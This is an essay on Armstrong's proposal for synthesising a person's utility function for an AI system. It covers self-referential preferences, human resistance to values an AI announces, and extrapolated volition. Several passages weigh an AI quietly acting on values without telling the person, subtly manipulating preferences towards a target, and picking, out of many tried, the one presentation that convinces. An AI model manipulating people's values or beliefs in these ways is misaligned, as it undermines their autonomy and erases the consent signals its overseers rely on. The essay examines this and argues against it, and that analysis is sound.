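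Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a similar restriction on a person's reasons for choosing. In one of his puzzles, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in all. Mr. Z., whom he trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But the bonus would make taking one box more profitable and therefore rational, so it would earn no bonus. The same reasoning applies to taking both. Gaifman concludes that the promise cannot give Adam a reason for either choice, so Adam should disregard it and take the $20.

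In a companion puzzle, Mr. Z. promises the bonus if Adam acts rationally. Adam takes both boxes and gets the bonus. This causes no contradiction, but the bonus still gives him no extra reason to take the second box. If opening that box cost him $11, paying would be irrational because the box contains only $10, so he would also lose the bonus.

If self-reinforcing preferences are like this second puzzle, Armstrong is right to set self-endorsement to zero. When someone wants a simple moral system, the simplicity of that wish gives her no further reason to want one, so raising the wish's weight from 1 to 2 counts the same attitude twice. The parallel is weaker for self-undermining preferences. By the same reasoning, the woman who distrusts slogans should give her own slogan full weight, although she may sincerely distrust it too. Gaifman's principle concerns reasons for an action, and a rule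 that someone only half trusts can still be a reason to act.

Loops are not always visible in the preferences themselves. In another of Gaifman's puzzles, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to pay it back with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is good at predicting behaviour, warns Eve that he probably won't keep his promise, but predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve trusts experts according to their track records. When she gives Cassandra's estimates a weight of 80% and her own earlier ones 20%, lending looks unwise. But refusing would make Cassandra's second prediction false and lower her weight to, say, 70%, at which lending looks worthwhile. Lending would make the prediction true and raise Cassandra's weight again.

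Gaifman answers that Eve can't use an expert's advice to make a choice while using that same choice to assess the expert. She should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation and refuse the loan. Her policy of trusting people with good records is an ordinary preference about procedure, and it doesn't mention itself. It forms a loop only because of what Cassandra happened to predict. A value learner could not find such loops just by checking the wording of each preference.

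Gaifman allows standards for choosing among standards, provided that each level applies only to lower ones. For example, a man who finds it distasteful to be guided only by money can use that higher standard to reject a lower one. This restriction causes two problems for a value learner. First, when the woman says that all simple rules should count for less, the system has to take her to mean only the simple rules below her own. She might accept the correction, but it changes what she said. Second, nothing about Martin's two wishes shows which belongs on the higher level, and whichever wish the designers put there keeps its full weight and eliminates the other.

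A reader of Armstrong's proposal suggested copying every preference onto each level and letting each copy act only on the level immediately below. One could then add more levels and see whether the weights at the bottom settle. This amounts to repeated recalculation and has the same weakness. The woman's opinion has a weight of 1 on the top level, 0 on the next and 1 on the one after that, so its weight at the bottom depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even.

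### Probability in place of truth

Another response to the liar sentence, besides levels, is to use probabilities. In 1936, Alfred Tarski published a proof that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own definition of truth. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Paul Christiano and three others, presents a result from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop that gets around part of this limit. A language that cannot define its own truth can still contain a function that gives the probability of each of the language's sentences.

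A sentence can state that its own probability is below 1/2. If a reasoner gave it a probability of 0.3 and knew this, he would be certain that the sentence was true and should give it a probability of 1. If he gave it 0.7, he would be certain that it was false and should give it 0. Only a probability of exactly 1/2 can avoid contradiction, and only if the reasoner can't know his own probability exactly. He can be sure that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around 1/2, but not that it equals 1/2.

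This is close to the graded answer for the self-undermining preference, and the proof also relies on a fixed-point theorem. Like Brouwer's theorem, the proof shows that suitable values exist but gives no practical way to compute them. The result concerns what a reasoner should believe about sentences, so anyone applying it to preferences would still have to justify treating a preference's weight like a probability. Armstrong thinks formal contradictions of this kind can be solved, and worries more about people who would reject any answer a system computed for them.

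### Rank by mutual approval

Armstrong mentions another possible tool, which comes from Google's method of ranking web pages. A page is important if important pages link to it. This definition is circular, but one can still compute importance by giving all pages equal shares and then repeatedly passing the shares along the links until they stop changing. Aaronson's *Eigenmorality* applies the idea to people, tentatively defining a moral person as one who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Everyone starts with the same number of credits and gains more by cooperating with people who have many. The final shares form what mathematicians call the principal eigenvector of a table recording who cooperates with whom.

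Applying this method to preferences would give each one a share of the total weight based on how much other heavily weighted preferences endorse it. Because only shares matter, two preferences that fully endorse each other would receive equal shares, and their weights couldn't grow without limit.

But the method ignores how strongly the person initially held each preference. Suppose four of a man's preferences concern self-discipline and fully endorse one another. Three others concern affection and also fully endorse one another, and neither group approves or disapproves of the other. In every round, each preference collects the credits of the others in its group, so credits triple in the group of four and double in the group of three. Affection's share of the total falls from 43% to about 1% after ten rounds, and continues towards zero. This would happen even if the man cared far more about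 affection, so the method fails Armstrong's test that strong preferences should strongly influence the result.

Aaronson describes a similar failure among people. In his example, 98% of a population are kind to one another and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are kind among themselves and hostile to the majority. His measure rates the 98% as almost perfectly good and their victims as almost perfectly evil.

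Designers would also have to decide how to treat disapproval. Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tried two versions on computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In "eigenjesus", cooperation scores range from 0 to 1, so a player never does worse by cooperating. In "eigenmoses", they range from −1 to 1, so a player gains by defecting against bad players. The program that always cooperated came first under eigenjesus but below the median under eigenmoses. Armstrong's floor at zero resembles eigenjesus in one respect, because a preference gains nothing when a discredited preference disapproves of it, whereas under eigenmoses it can gain. Aaronson accepts that choosing between such measures is itself a moral judgement, so none of them can be the ultimate basis of morality. He still thinks one could be useful, as Google's ranking is.

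### A regress that sometimes settles

Someone who is unsure how to resolve a conflict may also be unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end. Philosophers studying uncertainty about moral and rational norms have asked whether such a regress can still lead to a definite answer, and under some conditions it does.

Suppose an act will turn out to be worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A woman gives equal credence to two rules for valuing it. One rule takes the average, and the more cautious rule takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case. The rules give 1/2 and 1/4. She is unsure which is right, so she applies the same two rules to these figures and gets 3/8 and 5/16. Further rounds bring both figures closer to 1/3. The figures never become equal in a finite number of rounds, but 1/3 is the only value that lies between them in every round.

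The range keeps shrinking because both rules give a value strictly between the extremes. The argument also requires a finite number of rules that respond smoothly to small changes, can assign any act a value on a common scale, and keep the same probabilities at every level. People's opinions about how to settle conflicts between their preferences may not meet these conditions.

If one rule's valuation never moves towards the others, it can determine the final result. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. A man gives 99% credence to taking the average and 1% to considering only the worst case. The averaging rule values the act at 0.99 in the first round, about 0.98 in the second and about 0.37 after a hundred, and the value keeps falling towards zero. The rule he almost entirely rejects therefore determines the answer, which doesn't seem a fair account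 of what he thinks. If he also gives some credence to considering only the best case, the values still range from 0 to 1 after every round.

### All-or-nothing values

The total utilitarians who reject a mixture of 99.99% utilitarianism and 0.01% something else are similarly uncompromising. Their attitude makes sense if they accept the theory because it alone avoids certain unwelcome conclusions, as one of its defenders has argued. Even a small addition could bring those conclusions back. Armstrong does not think the conclusions are real problems.

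To see how this can prevent a fixed point, suppose a utilitarian's other values would normally make up 30% of her utility function. She objects to their having any share, strongly enough to remove them. Once they are gone, she has nothing to object to, so they regain their 30% and her objection returns, which means that no share is consistent. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because it requires continuity, and her objection jumps from nothing to full strength as soon as the share rises above zero.

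One could make the utilitarian's objection grow smoothly with x, the share of other values. If her objection reduces that share by cx, then x = 0.3 − cx, so x = 0.3 / (1 + c). A fixed point now exists, but c would have to be 2,999 to bring the share down to 0.01%, and she would still object to even 0.01%.

It is more natural to treat her objection as a standing preference that remains in force when nothing violates it, as a law against theft does when nobody steals. The system could then compare finished utility functions and give her wish for purity its own weight. Suppose utilitarianism has a weight of 0.7 and her other values 0.3, and a good compromise satisfies each to 80%. The compromise scores 0.8. The pure version scores 0.7 plus the weight of her wish for purity, so she gets the pure version only if that wish has a weight above 0.1. This seems a reasonable way to treat her, but it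 lets people make demands about the final form of U_H, which Armstrong's later rule does not allow.

A person's future values cause a different difficulty when they are all-or-nothing. Imagine that a man's religious faith will either take over his life or disappear, with equal probability. A system that gives his faith its expected weight will settle on one half, a compromise he won't want in either future. He may reasonably want his own values to agree with those the system pursues on his behalf. The system could satisfy this wish by manipulating him into a moderate faith, which he might resent. Armstrong thinks that a wish for moral growth need not cause trouble by itself. The difficulty comes from combining it with a wish for the system to follow whatever values emerge.

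### Wanting to be badly off

A self-undermining desire also causes trouble for a theory of welfare on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In the standard example, a man, Epimenides, has two desires. He wants an apple, with an intensity of 5, and does not get it, which counts as −5. He also wants his life to go badly, with an intensity of 10. The theory contradicts itself whether or not this second desire is satisfied. If it is, his welfare is −5 + 10 = 5, so his life goes well and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not, his welfare is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

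The contradiction arises only when the desire is strong enough to change whether Epimenides' life counts as going badly. If his desire to be badly off had an intensity of only 2, satisfying it would raise his welfare to −3, and his life would still go badly, as he wished. If the rest of his life were worth 20, frustrating a desire of intensity 10 would lower his welfare to 10, which is also consistent because his life would still go well.

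The opposite desire allows more than one answer. Suppose he still lacks the apple but wants his life to go well, with an intensity of 10. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 5, so his life does go well. If it is not satisfied, his welfare is −15, so his life does not go well. Both results are consistent, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends the theory against the broader complaint that getting what one wants can be bad for a person. He argues that each supposedly defective kind of desire, including the desire to be badly off, either is not defective or is defective in a way the theory can accommodate. The milder version of Epimenides shows how this could be right about many cases, since he benefits slightly from getting what he wants but remains badly off overall. But this reply cannot by itself remove the contradiction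 when the desire is so strong that satisfying it would make him well off overall.

Another reply counts only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, and assumes that nobody would then want to be badly off. That assumption is doubtful, because a man who has done something terrible may know all the facts, reason clearly and still believe he deserves a bad life. One could instead exclude all desires about one's own welfare, much as Armstrong excludes self-endorsement, but this would also exclude the ordinary wish for one's life to go well.

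Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, keeps the troublesome desire and lets satisfaction come in degrees. How close a desire is to being satisfied then affects how well the person's life goes. To illustrate with a simple scale, suppose Epimenides's desire to be badly off is fully satisfied at a welfare of −15, fully frustrated at +15, and neither at zero. If W is his welfare, the degree of satisfaction is −W/15, and

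W = −5 + 10 × (−W/15).

The solution is W = −3. His life goes somewhat badly and his desire is satisfied to a degree of 0.2, without contradiction. As with the woman's opinion about slogans, a consistent solution exists only if intermediate values are allowed, not just all-or-nothing ones.

The solution is less convincing if Epimenides wants only that his life should go badly, and does not care how badly. At −3 his life is going badly, so he seems to have what he wants, yet on the scale his desire is only one-fifth satisfied. Defenders of the degree view would have to explain why closeness should matter to someone whose desire has a sharp threshold. They could reply that such a desire is unusual, which is probably true, but one person with such a desire is enough to create the paradox.

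Armstrong's synthesis does not equate U_H with welfare, so it can accommodate most people who want to be badly off. A penitent who wants to lose his job or give away his savings has preferences about jobs and savings, and the system can weigh these against his other preferences. The contradiction returns if he wants U_H itself to go unsatisfied, because he then opposes any function the system computes for him.

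## Preferring to reject values because they were imposed

Few people want their own values to go unsatisfied, but many react in a way that has a similar effect, and this worries Armstrong more. When a system tells them "this is what you really prefer", they reject the claim, largely because a machine made it. In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong compares this reaction to a preference for rejecting any U_H that a synthesis process computes. He thinks almost everyone has this preference to a weak degree.

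### A reaction to every announcement

Let f(U) be the utility function that a person claims as her own after the system announces U. She accepts the announcement if f(U) = U, meaning that U is a fixed point of f. If f(U) differs from U for every U, she rejects every announced utility function, even one she would have endorsed had she thought of it herself.

A single trade-off shows when this can happen. Suppose Ruth has to balance family against career, and let x be the share of weight, from 0 to 1, that the system says she gives to family. If she always answers 1 − x, she claims 0.2 when the system announces 0.8, but she agrees when it announces 0.5. If she instead adds 0.2 to any figure below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from any other figure, she never agrees. A system that adopted each of her corrections and announced it could then alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

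The difference is the jump at one half. If Ruth's answers change gradually, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a figure she accepts, so she can reject every figure only if her answers jump somewhere. She claims almost 0.7 if the system announces slightly less than one half, but 0.3 if it announces exactly one half. Such answers can hardly reflect how she weighs family against career, and suggest that she objects to being told what she values.

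Even when a fixed point exists, it may not show what she wants. Someone who always answers 1 − x will accept 1/2 however much she loves her family. A more realistic contrarian exaggerates her own view. If Ruth's figure is 0.7, she might answer 0.8 when the system announces 0.6, and 0.6 when it announces 0.8, but accept 0.7. The system could then discover her view by looking for the figure she doesn't resist, but this wouldn't work for people who resist even the right answer.

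The system could also avoid provoking Ruth by acting on 0.7 without telling her. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) describes an agent who falsifies any prediction about herself that she believes, and concludes that no general algorithm can predict what agents will do. But the agent has to know the prediction to defy it. If Ruth objects to a machine settling her values, though, the system would still be settling them, and in secret.

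### What the refusal might mean

Ruth may simply think the figure is wrong. If she believes it should be 0.7 and the system's figure is 0.4, she would correct a friend who made the same mistake, and she would accept a better figure from anyone.

Or she may object to how the system reached its figure, perhaps because it read her messages without asking. She might then reject 0.7 from this system but accept it from a friend, or from the same system after a conversation. Her reaction depends on both the figure, x, and how it came about, s, so we would have to write it as f(x, s).

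She may also want to choose her own values, and so insist on making the decision herself even if she thinks the figure is correct and the method fair. Armstrong suggests that people object to the way the result was imposed on them rather than to the result itself. He compares this to what he calls a gratification, a preference about how one achieves something, such as wanting to win a game by a clever move.

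These attitudes can occur together, but a system could try to separate them. It could show Ruth its own figure next to one she wrote down earlier, without saying which is which. If she rejects the system's figure without knowing its source, she disagrees with its content. If she rejects it only after learning where it came from, she objects to the source. To find out whether she objects to the method or wants to be the author, the system could let her approve a method in advance and see whether she accepts the result.

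### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm published a theory of such refusals in 1966. When people lose a freedom, or think they might, they feel an urge to restore it, which he called reactance. They find the threatened option more attractive and think less of whoever threatened it. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, note that Brehm found more reactance when the restriction seemed personal. For example, getting an order from a superior provokes more reactance than finding that a shop has run out of a flavour of ice cream. Being told what one really wants is also highly personal, so it may provoke strong reactance.

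Brehm thought that people could react even against instructions to do what they already wanted. In his example, Mr Smith often plays golf on Sunday afternoons and occasionally potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday his wife tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and he then wants most to potter in his workshop. Like the version of Ruth who has no fixed point, he resists the right answer. But Mr Smith is only an illustration, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann still listed this kind of reaction as a subject for future research.

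Their own experiments tested advice that went against people's preferences. In the first, 130 students read about four granola bars. Bar C was tastier than bar B and had fewer calories, and bar A was better than bar D in the same way, so almost everyone chose A or C. Before choosing, each student read a recommendation for or against B or C from either a health magazine or a shopper at a tasting. When the magazine recommended C, 71% chose it, but when it advised against C, 93% did. The shopper's advice made no significant difference.

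In the second experiment, with 90 students, some expected that they might receive the bar they chose, and others expected that they might receive one picked at random. The third and fourth experiments, with 119 and 99 students, used a questionnaire to measure how readily people resent restrictions. In the fourth, the options were small cars and the advice came from a motoring magazine. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose the attractive option.

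| Group | Expert advised against it | Expert recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Bars: might receive their choice | 95% | 65% |
| Bars: might receive a random bar | 44% | 75% |
| Bars: more prone to reactance | 79% | 53% |
| Bars: less prone to reactance | 36% | 63% |
| Cars: more prone to reactance | 92% | 47% |
| Cars: less prone to reactance | 52% | 53% |

Students went against the magazine's advice when their choice might have consequences, and in that condition they were unusually confident that they had chosen correctly. This should worry anyone who plans to test a synthesis in a trial where nothing depends on the result, because people may accept there what they would reject when the result matters. The third experiment also shows that averaging across groups can hide the effect of advice. About 58% of the two groups combined chose bar C whether the magazine was for or against it, although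 the advice had pushed the groups in opposite directions.

The experiments used small groups, with about 16 students per condition in the first. Every student received some advice, so we can't tell what they would have chosen without any. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also inferred the students' preferences from earlier tests of the products. Still, they found the backlash when an expert contradicted what most students probably preferred, but not when the expert agreed. This result fits the contrarian who accepts the right figure better than it fits the one who accepts none.

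*Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) supports Brehm's account of the mechanism with an experiment on 955 people. A two-step process, in which people first perceive a threat to their freedom and then feel reactance, fitted the data better than the alternatives. However, the participants were reacting to hints that someone wanted their advice, not to advice they had received.

### When the adviser is an AI system

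*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) comes closer to Armstrong's case. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot for about a month and filled in a questionnaire about their values. A language model then used the chats to fill in the same questionnaire for them. Each participant compared two unlabelled charts, one from their own answers and one from the model's. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. The fifteen did not know which chart came from a machine, so their choice reflects disagreement with the content rather than reactance.

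Participants then read the model's reasons and often raised specific objections. One laughed because the model had treated a cheap kebab as evidence that he did not care about wealth. Another complained that it had mistaken his curiosity about people for a wish to control them. But a man who had said that his country's security mattered to him accepted the model's judgment that it did not, though the only reason it gave was that he had never mentioned the subject. The participants were all in their twenties, nothing depended on the charts, and nobody received the same reading from a human for comparison.

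In four studies with 1,305 participants, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, examined how people behave when they think an AI system has predicted their choice. In the first study, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box held $1. The second held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Its contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% took only the second box, compared with 26% when its contents had been set by a random wheel. They seem to have treated the system as if it already knew what they would do.

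These participants did not learn the prediction before choosing, so anyone who wanted to prove the system wrong could not have known how. In the fourth study, they played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The system always predicted that they would take two boxes, and their choices matched that prediction 51% of the time at first and 59% by the end. Money probably explains some of the increase, because anyone who noticed the pattern would know that taking one box earned nothing.

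Another experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), looked for reactance directly. People who considered themselves experts became less willing to take advice from a system that always gave it. The decline was larger among those the system had contradicted less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were annoyed at being contradicted.

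These experiments suggest that people will sometimes accept a machine's account of them too easily, a danger that Armstrong's example does not illustrate. However, none of the experiments directly told participants what they really preferred and then measured what they claimed to prefer.

### Ignoring the objection or reducing it

Armstrong is not sure that the refusal is much of a problem. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* offers two brief replies. If a person will disagree equally with anything the system announces, the system may as well ignore the disagreement. If she will disagree more with some announcements than others, it can try to reduce the disagreement, weighing this against her other values. The table's scores for three versions of Ruth's utility function are invented.

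| Version | Value by her other preferences | If she objects equally (−2 each) | If she objects unequally (−5, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If Ruth objects equally to all three versions, version A still ranks highest, so ignoring her objection does no harm if the system is going to choose one of them. But the system might instead let Ruth settle the matter herself. If that option had a value of 7 and she had no objection to it, it would rank above every version once her objection to them is counted. An equal objection can therefore be a reason not to impose any version, even though it doesn't change which one is best.

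The size of the disagreement also matters. When a reader questioned him about this, Armstrong imagined someone insisting that her true preferences differed from U_H "in subtle ways". If Ruth changed every figure by 0.01, no figure would be a fixed point, but her life would be much the same whichever figure the system used.

Reducing the disagreement has its own risk. It can favor flattering or vague descriptions, because people object to those least. Hardly anyone would dispute "you care about both your family and your work", but it doesn't help Ruth decide whether to accept a promotion.

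The synthesis can also treat her refusal as a preference about process. Armstrong allows U_H to score histories as well as outcomes, so it can give a lower score to a life in which a machine dictated Ruth's values. Her refusal then has a definite weight, like the total utilitarian's standing wish for purity, and causes no paradox. This works well if she accepts some ways of arriving at 0.7, since the system can choose one. But if she wants no machine to work out her values by any method, she is asking for no synthesis at all. Armstrong's rule lets people's preferences change how the synthesis works, but it doesn't let them stop it.

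### Taking part in the construction

Armstrong credits Tim Genewein with suggesting that the person help build U_H. Because the system constructs U_H instead of discovering it, it has some room for choice and could make a first version, then refine it with the person. For example, it could show Ruth the decisions it had relied on, such as a promotion she turned down, ask which of them she regrets, and let her set the figure instead of announcing 0.7.

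Repeated announcements and corrections would not be enough. If Ruth always answers 0.2 away from the announced figure, and the system moves halfway to her answer each time, it can end up back where it started. It announces 0.4, she answers 0.6, and it moves to 0.5. She then answers 0.3, and it goes back to 0.4. To avoid this loop, the system has to let her name a figure before it suggests one.

Taking part answers an objection to the method and makes her partly the author. It may also make her too ready to agree, like the man who gave up his stated concern for his country's security after reading a fluent explanation. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend adding "friction". A system would ask what the person thinks before presenting its interpretation, give reasons for and against that interpretation, show how uncertain it is, and link to the conversations it relied on.

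Participation can also be a sham. If the system steers every conversation towards 0.7, it consults Ruth but her answers don't affect the figure. Designers could check for this by starting several people from the same record and seeing whether different answers lead to different figures.

### Steering people towards U_H

More troublingly, Armstrong suggests that if the designers were confident that U_H was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. When a reader of the agenda asked why anyone would want that, Armstrong replied that people have inconsistent preferences and are likely to object to a machine telling them what they prefer.

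The reader suggested letting people protest and change U_H as they liked, since they might eventually learn that being capricious with their AI did not serve them well. If they discovered that the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less. Letting people learn from their mistakes works best when the mistakes do little lasting harm. Ruth can try a figure of 0.5 for a month and then change it, but she may not get a second chance at the promotion.

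The warning about trust is plausible, but one recent experiment suggests that discovery does not always damage trust. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recognised, without being told, that an AI system was using their personal information to tailor its arguments. Their rankings of the options still shifted, and they did not rate the system any worse. However, tailoring an argument is much milder than secretly reshaping what somebody wants, and people might be far less forgiving if they discovered that.

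Manipulation would be a bad idea even if nobody discovered it. Armstrong expects people's other preferences to rule out forcibly rewriting them to want U_H, and most people would presumably object to subtle rewriting too. Manipulation would also make their agreement worthless as evidence. A system that can move Ruth to 0.7 can probably move her to 0.2, and she would agree to either. Her refusals may sometimes be contrariness, but they are one of the few signs the system's designers have that a synthesis has gone wrong.

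## Preferences about how one's preferences should change

Ruth may reject every number a machine assigns to her family and her career, and still hope to have a wiser view in ten years. Most people expect their preferences to change, and they have opinions about which changes they would welcome. They would be glad if experience changed their preferences, but dismayed if someone changed them by hypnosis. A value learner can miss what these opinions imply if it considers only present preferences. To take future preferences into account, it needs the opinions to decide which futures count.

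### Conditional meta-preferences

Armstrong points out that many meta-preferences are conditional on some fact or event. Someone may want to adopt a philosophical position if she hears a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. Less admirably, a man may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but to drop it if most of his friends do.

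One can often describe the same attitude either way. Someone who loves chocolate will buy the same sweets as someone who loves delicious things and finds chocolate delicious. The difference matters when a system can influence whether the condition comes true. For example, a woman might want to abandon her cause if it leads to disaster. Its opponents could then use the system to arrange a small disaster.

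The wish "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it" sounds open-minded but is especially easy to exploit, because whether a theory convinces her depends on the presenter's skill as well as the theory's merits. Suppose a system can predict her reactions, and each way of presenting a theory has an independent 10% chance of convincing her. If the system tries twenty presentations on its model of her, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. It can then show her only that one. If the same is true of a rival theory, whoever controls the system can choose which of the two she will believe. A value learner that follows her wish would then treat the chosen belief as her own.

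The theory's length adds to the problem. If it has fifty steps whose errors are independent, and she is right to be 98% confident in each, the chance that all of them are sound is about 36%. She may feel much surer than that after agreeing with every step.

She could make the condition stricter by discounting persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, as when an orator could talk his audience into anything. But most people who love their home town would have come to love another town just as much if they had grown up there, and few of them would disown the attachment. This test also misses arguments that work only because of their content. She might do better to require that the theory survive a reply from an equally capable opponent who also has a model of her reactions. This would make it harder for one persuader to choose her beliefs, though it would not guarantee that her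 beliefs were true.

Common definitions of manipulation do not clearly cover this case. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. They also cite the view that influence is manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The woman knows which theory changed her mind, and she thought hard about it, but she does not know how many other presentations the system discarded.

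### Coherent extrapolated volition

If present wishes are so easy to exploit, a system might instead use the wishes we would come to have under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this for humanity as a whole. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

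| Clause | What it adds | Does it use meta-preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| We "knew more" | Correct facts, such as which box holds the diamond | No |
| We "thought faster" | More time and intelligence to work out what follows | No |
| We "were more the people we wished we were" | The changes we would make to ourselves | Yes |
| We "had grown up farther together" | The influence people would have on one another | No |
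| The extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" | Options stay open where our future choices are unpredictable | No |
| Our wishes "cohere rather than interfere" | Strong, clear agreement counts for more than weak or confused agreement | No |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Only the desires we would want included | Yes |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | Yes |

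To illustrate the third clause, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and wishes to become someone who hates nobody. This wish would grow stronger over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's volition. His conclusion relies both on the wish being about another desire and on how the wish would develop.

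The seventh clause applies earlier in the process. The system determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what his volition favours. The result can depend on how much he knows at that point. If the system had consulted Huckleberry Finn on the raft, he would probably have told it to leave out his sympathy for Jim. If he had first learned what was wrong with slavery, he might have told it to leave out his conscience instead.

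Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. He gives distant selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. If our most distant extrapolated selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to make everyone eat it. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should shut down safely instead of guessing.

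He intended the scheme to determine what process people, suitably extrapolated, would want in its place, and it might then replace itself. He did not intend it as a permanent government. He declared the essay obsolete when he published it. Within two days of writing it, he had come to think that a rule of compromise between people's wishes would make itself too hard to replace. He also acknowledged that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each consistent by its own standards.

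Armstrong's synthesis can include part of this idea. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* allows a system to consider futures in which a person changes herself in ways she wants. But Armstrong warns that the more weight the system gives to philosophy or extrapolation, the more likely it is to lose important values for the sake of a more elegant result.

### Deferring to an idealised self

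Extrapolation appeals to people who doubt that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes, but who still think that people can be wrong about what to value. On this view, something is valuable for a person because she would value it after suitable learning and reflection. A woman who tends the wrong grave, believing it is her mother's, is making a mistake because she would tend a different one if she knew. A man who supports a cause only to impress a friend might also be making a mistake, if he would drop the cause once he understood his motive.

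The example of the grave makes the view look easier than it is. The woman already has a settled aim, so information is enough to show her how to achieve it. The man can learn what his motive is and still not know whether it discredits the cause. He may decide that the cause is good however he came to it.

Improving someone's values is also hard to distinguish from replacing them. If people had a complete list of their values in their heads, we could check that a process had added knowledge and left the list alone. But if their values are whatever the process produces, we cannot reject the process for producing the wrong ones. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her idealised self would read it. She would probably call its effect brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had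 helped her see something she had missed.

Letting her idealised self choose the process would be circular, because she needs the process to find out who that self is. It also isn't enough for the person who emerges to approve of the process. Someone brainwashed into wanting only to make paperclips could easily approve of the brainwashing, since it gave her the values she now holds.

Relying on her present attitudes avoids the circle. However, she may be torn between several methods of reflection, and it isn't obvious why her opinions about method should overrule everything else she cares about. This is a version of Watson's objection to Frankfurt. If her favourite method led her to stop loving her children, she could reasonably reject it, but a theory that treats her present choice of method as final rules this out.

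Even an acceptable method may not give a definite answer. The order in which she reads books or meets people could affect which values she ends up with. It is also always possible to check more. A hundred copies of her reflecting for a million years might find a mistake that ten copies reflecting for a thousand years had missed. Ordinary deliberation has to stop because people have other things to do. But here the result of deliberation is supposed to determine what is valuable, so an arbitrary stopping point makes her values arbitrary as well.

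The view also makes people strangely passive. If the woman has finished reflecting, knows everything relevant and asks what she should do, the view implies that she should do whatever she would do with full information. That doesn't help her, because she already has full information. At some point she has to choose rather than predict what she would choose. If she can do that after reflecting, she can also do it earlier. For example, if she learned that her idealised self would be cruel, she could refuse to follow it.

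Defenders can reply that different methods might converge, or that some vagueness is harmless. Hardly any plausible version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. This supports a stronger power to forbid, like Yudkowsky's, which rules out what nearly all versions would reject. It gives much less support to acting on what one version would demand.

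Some go further and say that people should bet on convergence. They argue that people gain by deferring to their idealised selves if the methods converge, and lose nothing if the methods don't, because then no answer is wrong. But someone with firm convictions can lose by deferring, since she might give up a cause she thinks worth fighting for just because one method was used rather than another. It therefore seems better to treat idealised selves as advisers, whom people can trust more on some questions than on others.

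### When reflection stops in the wrong place

Armstrong has a more practical worry, that reflection can end with values that are stable and terrible if it goes badly. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* considers someone who revises her morality until she no longer wants to change it. She starts from her original values but uses only her revised ones to decide when to stop.

Errors make this more likely. Suppose she is trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with protecting individual freedom. If she drops either value at any point, the problem becomes much easier, and she will probably never take that value up again. As a hypothetical example, if each step of reflection had a 1% chance of permanently removing any given value, that value would have about a 13% chance of surviving 200 steps. Someone who started with twenty values would have fewer than three left on average,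 and might be pleased with how consistent they were.

Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reducing errors, settling most of the values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognise bad end points. A reader suggested that resolving an inconsistency should never make someone's morality less complex, and Armstrong recalled having proposed something similar. Another reader objected that a simpler morality can be a better one, as it is when someone gives up separate moral rules for people of different races. Others proposed that people should decide how they want their values to keep changing instead of looking for a final state.

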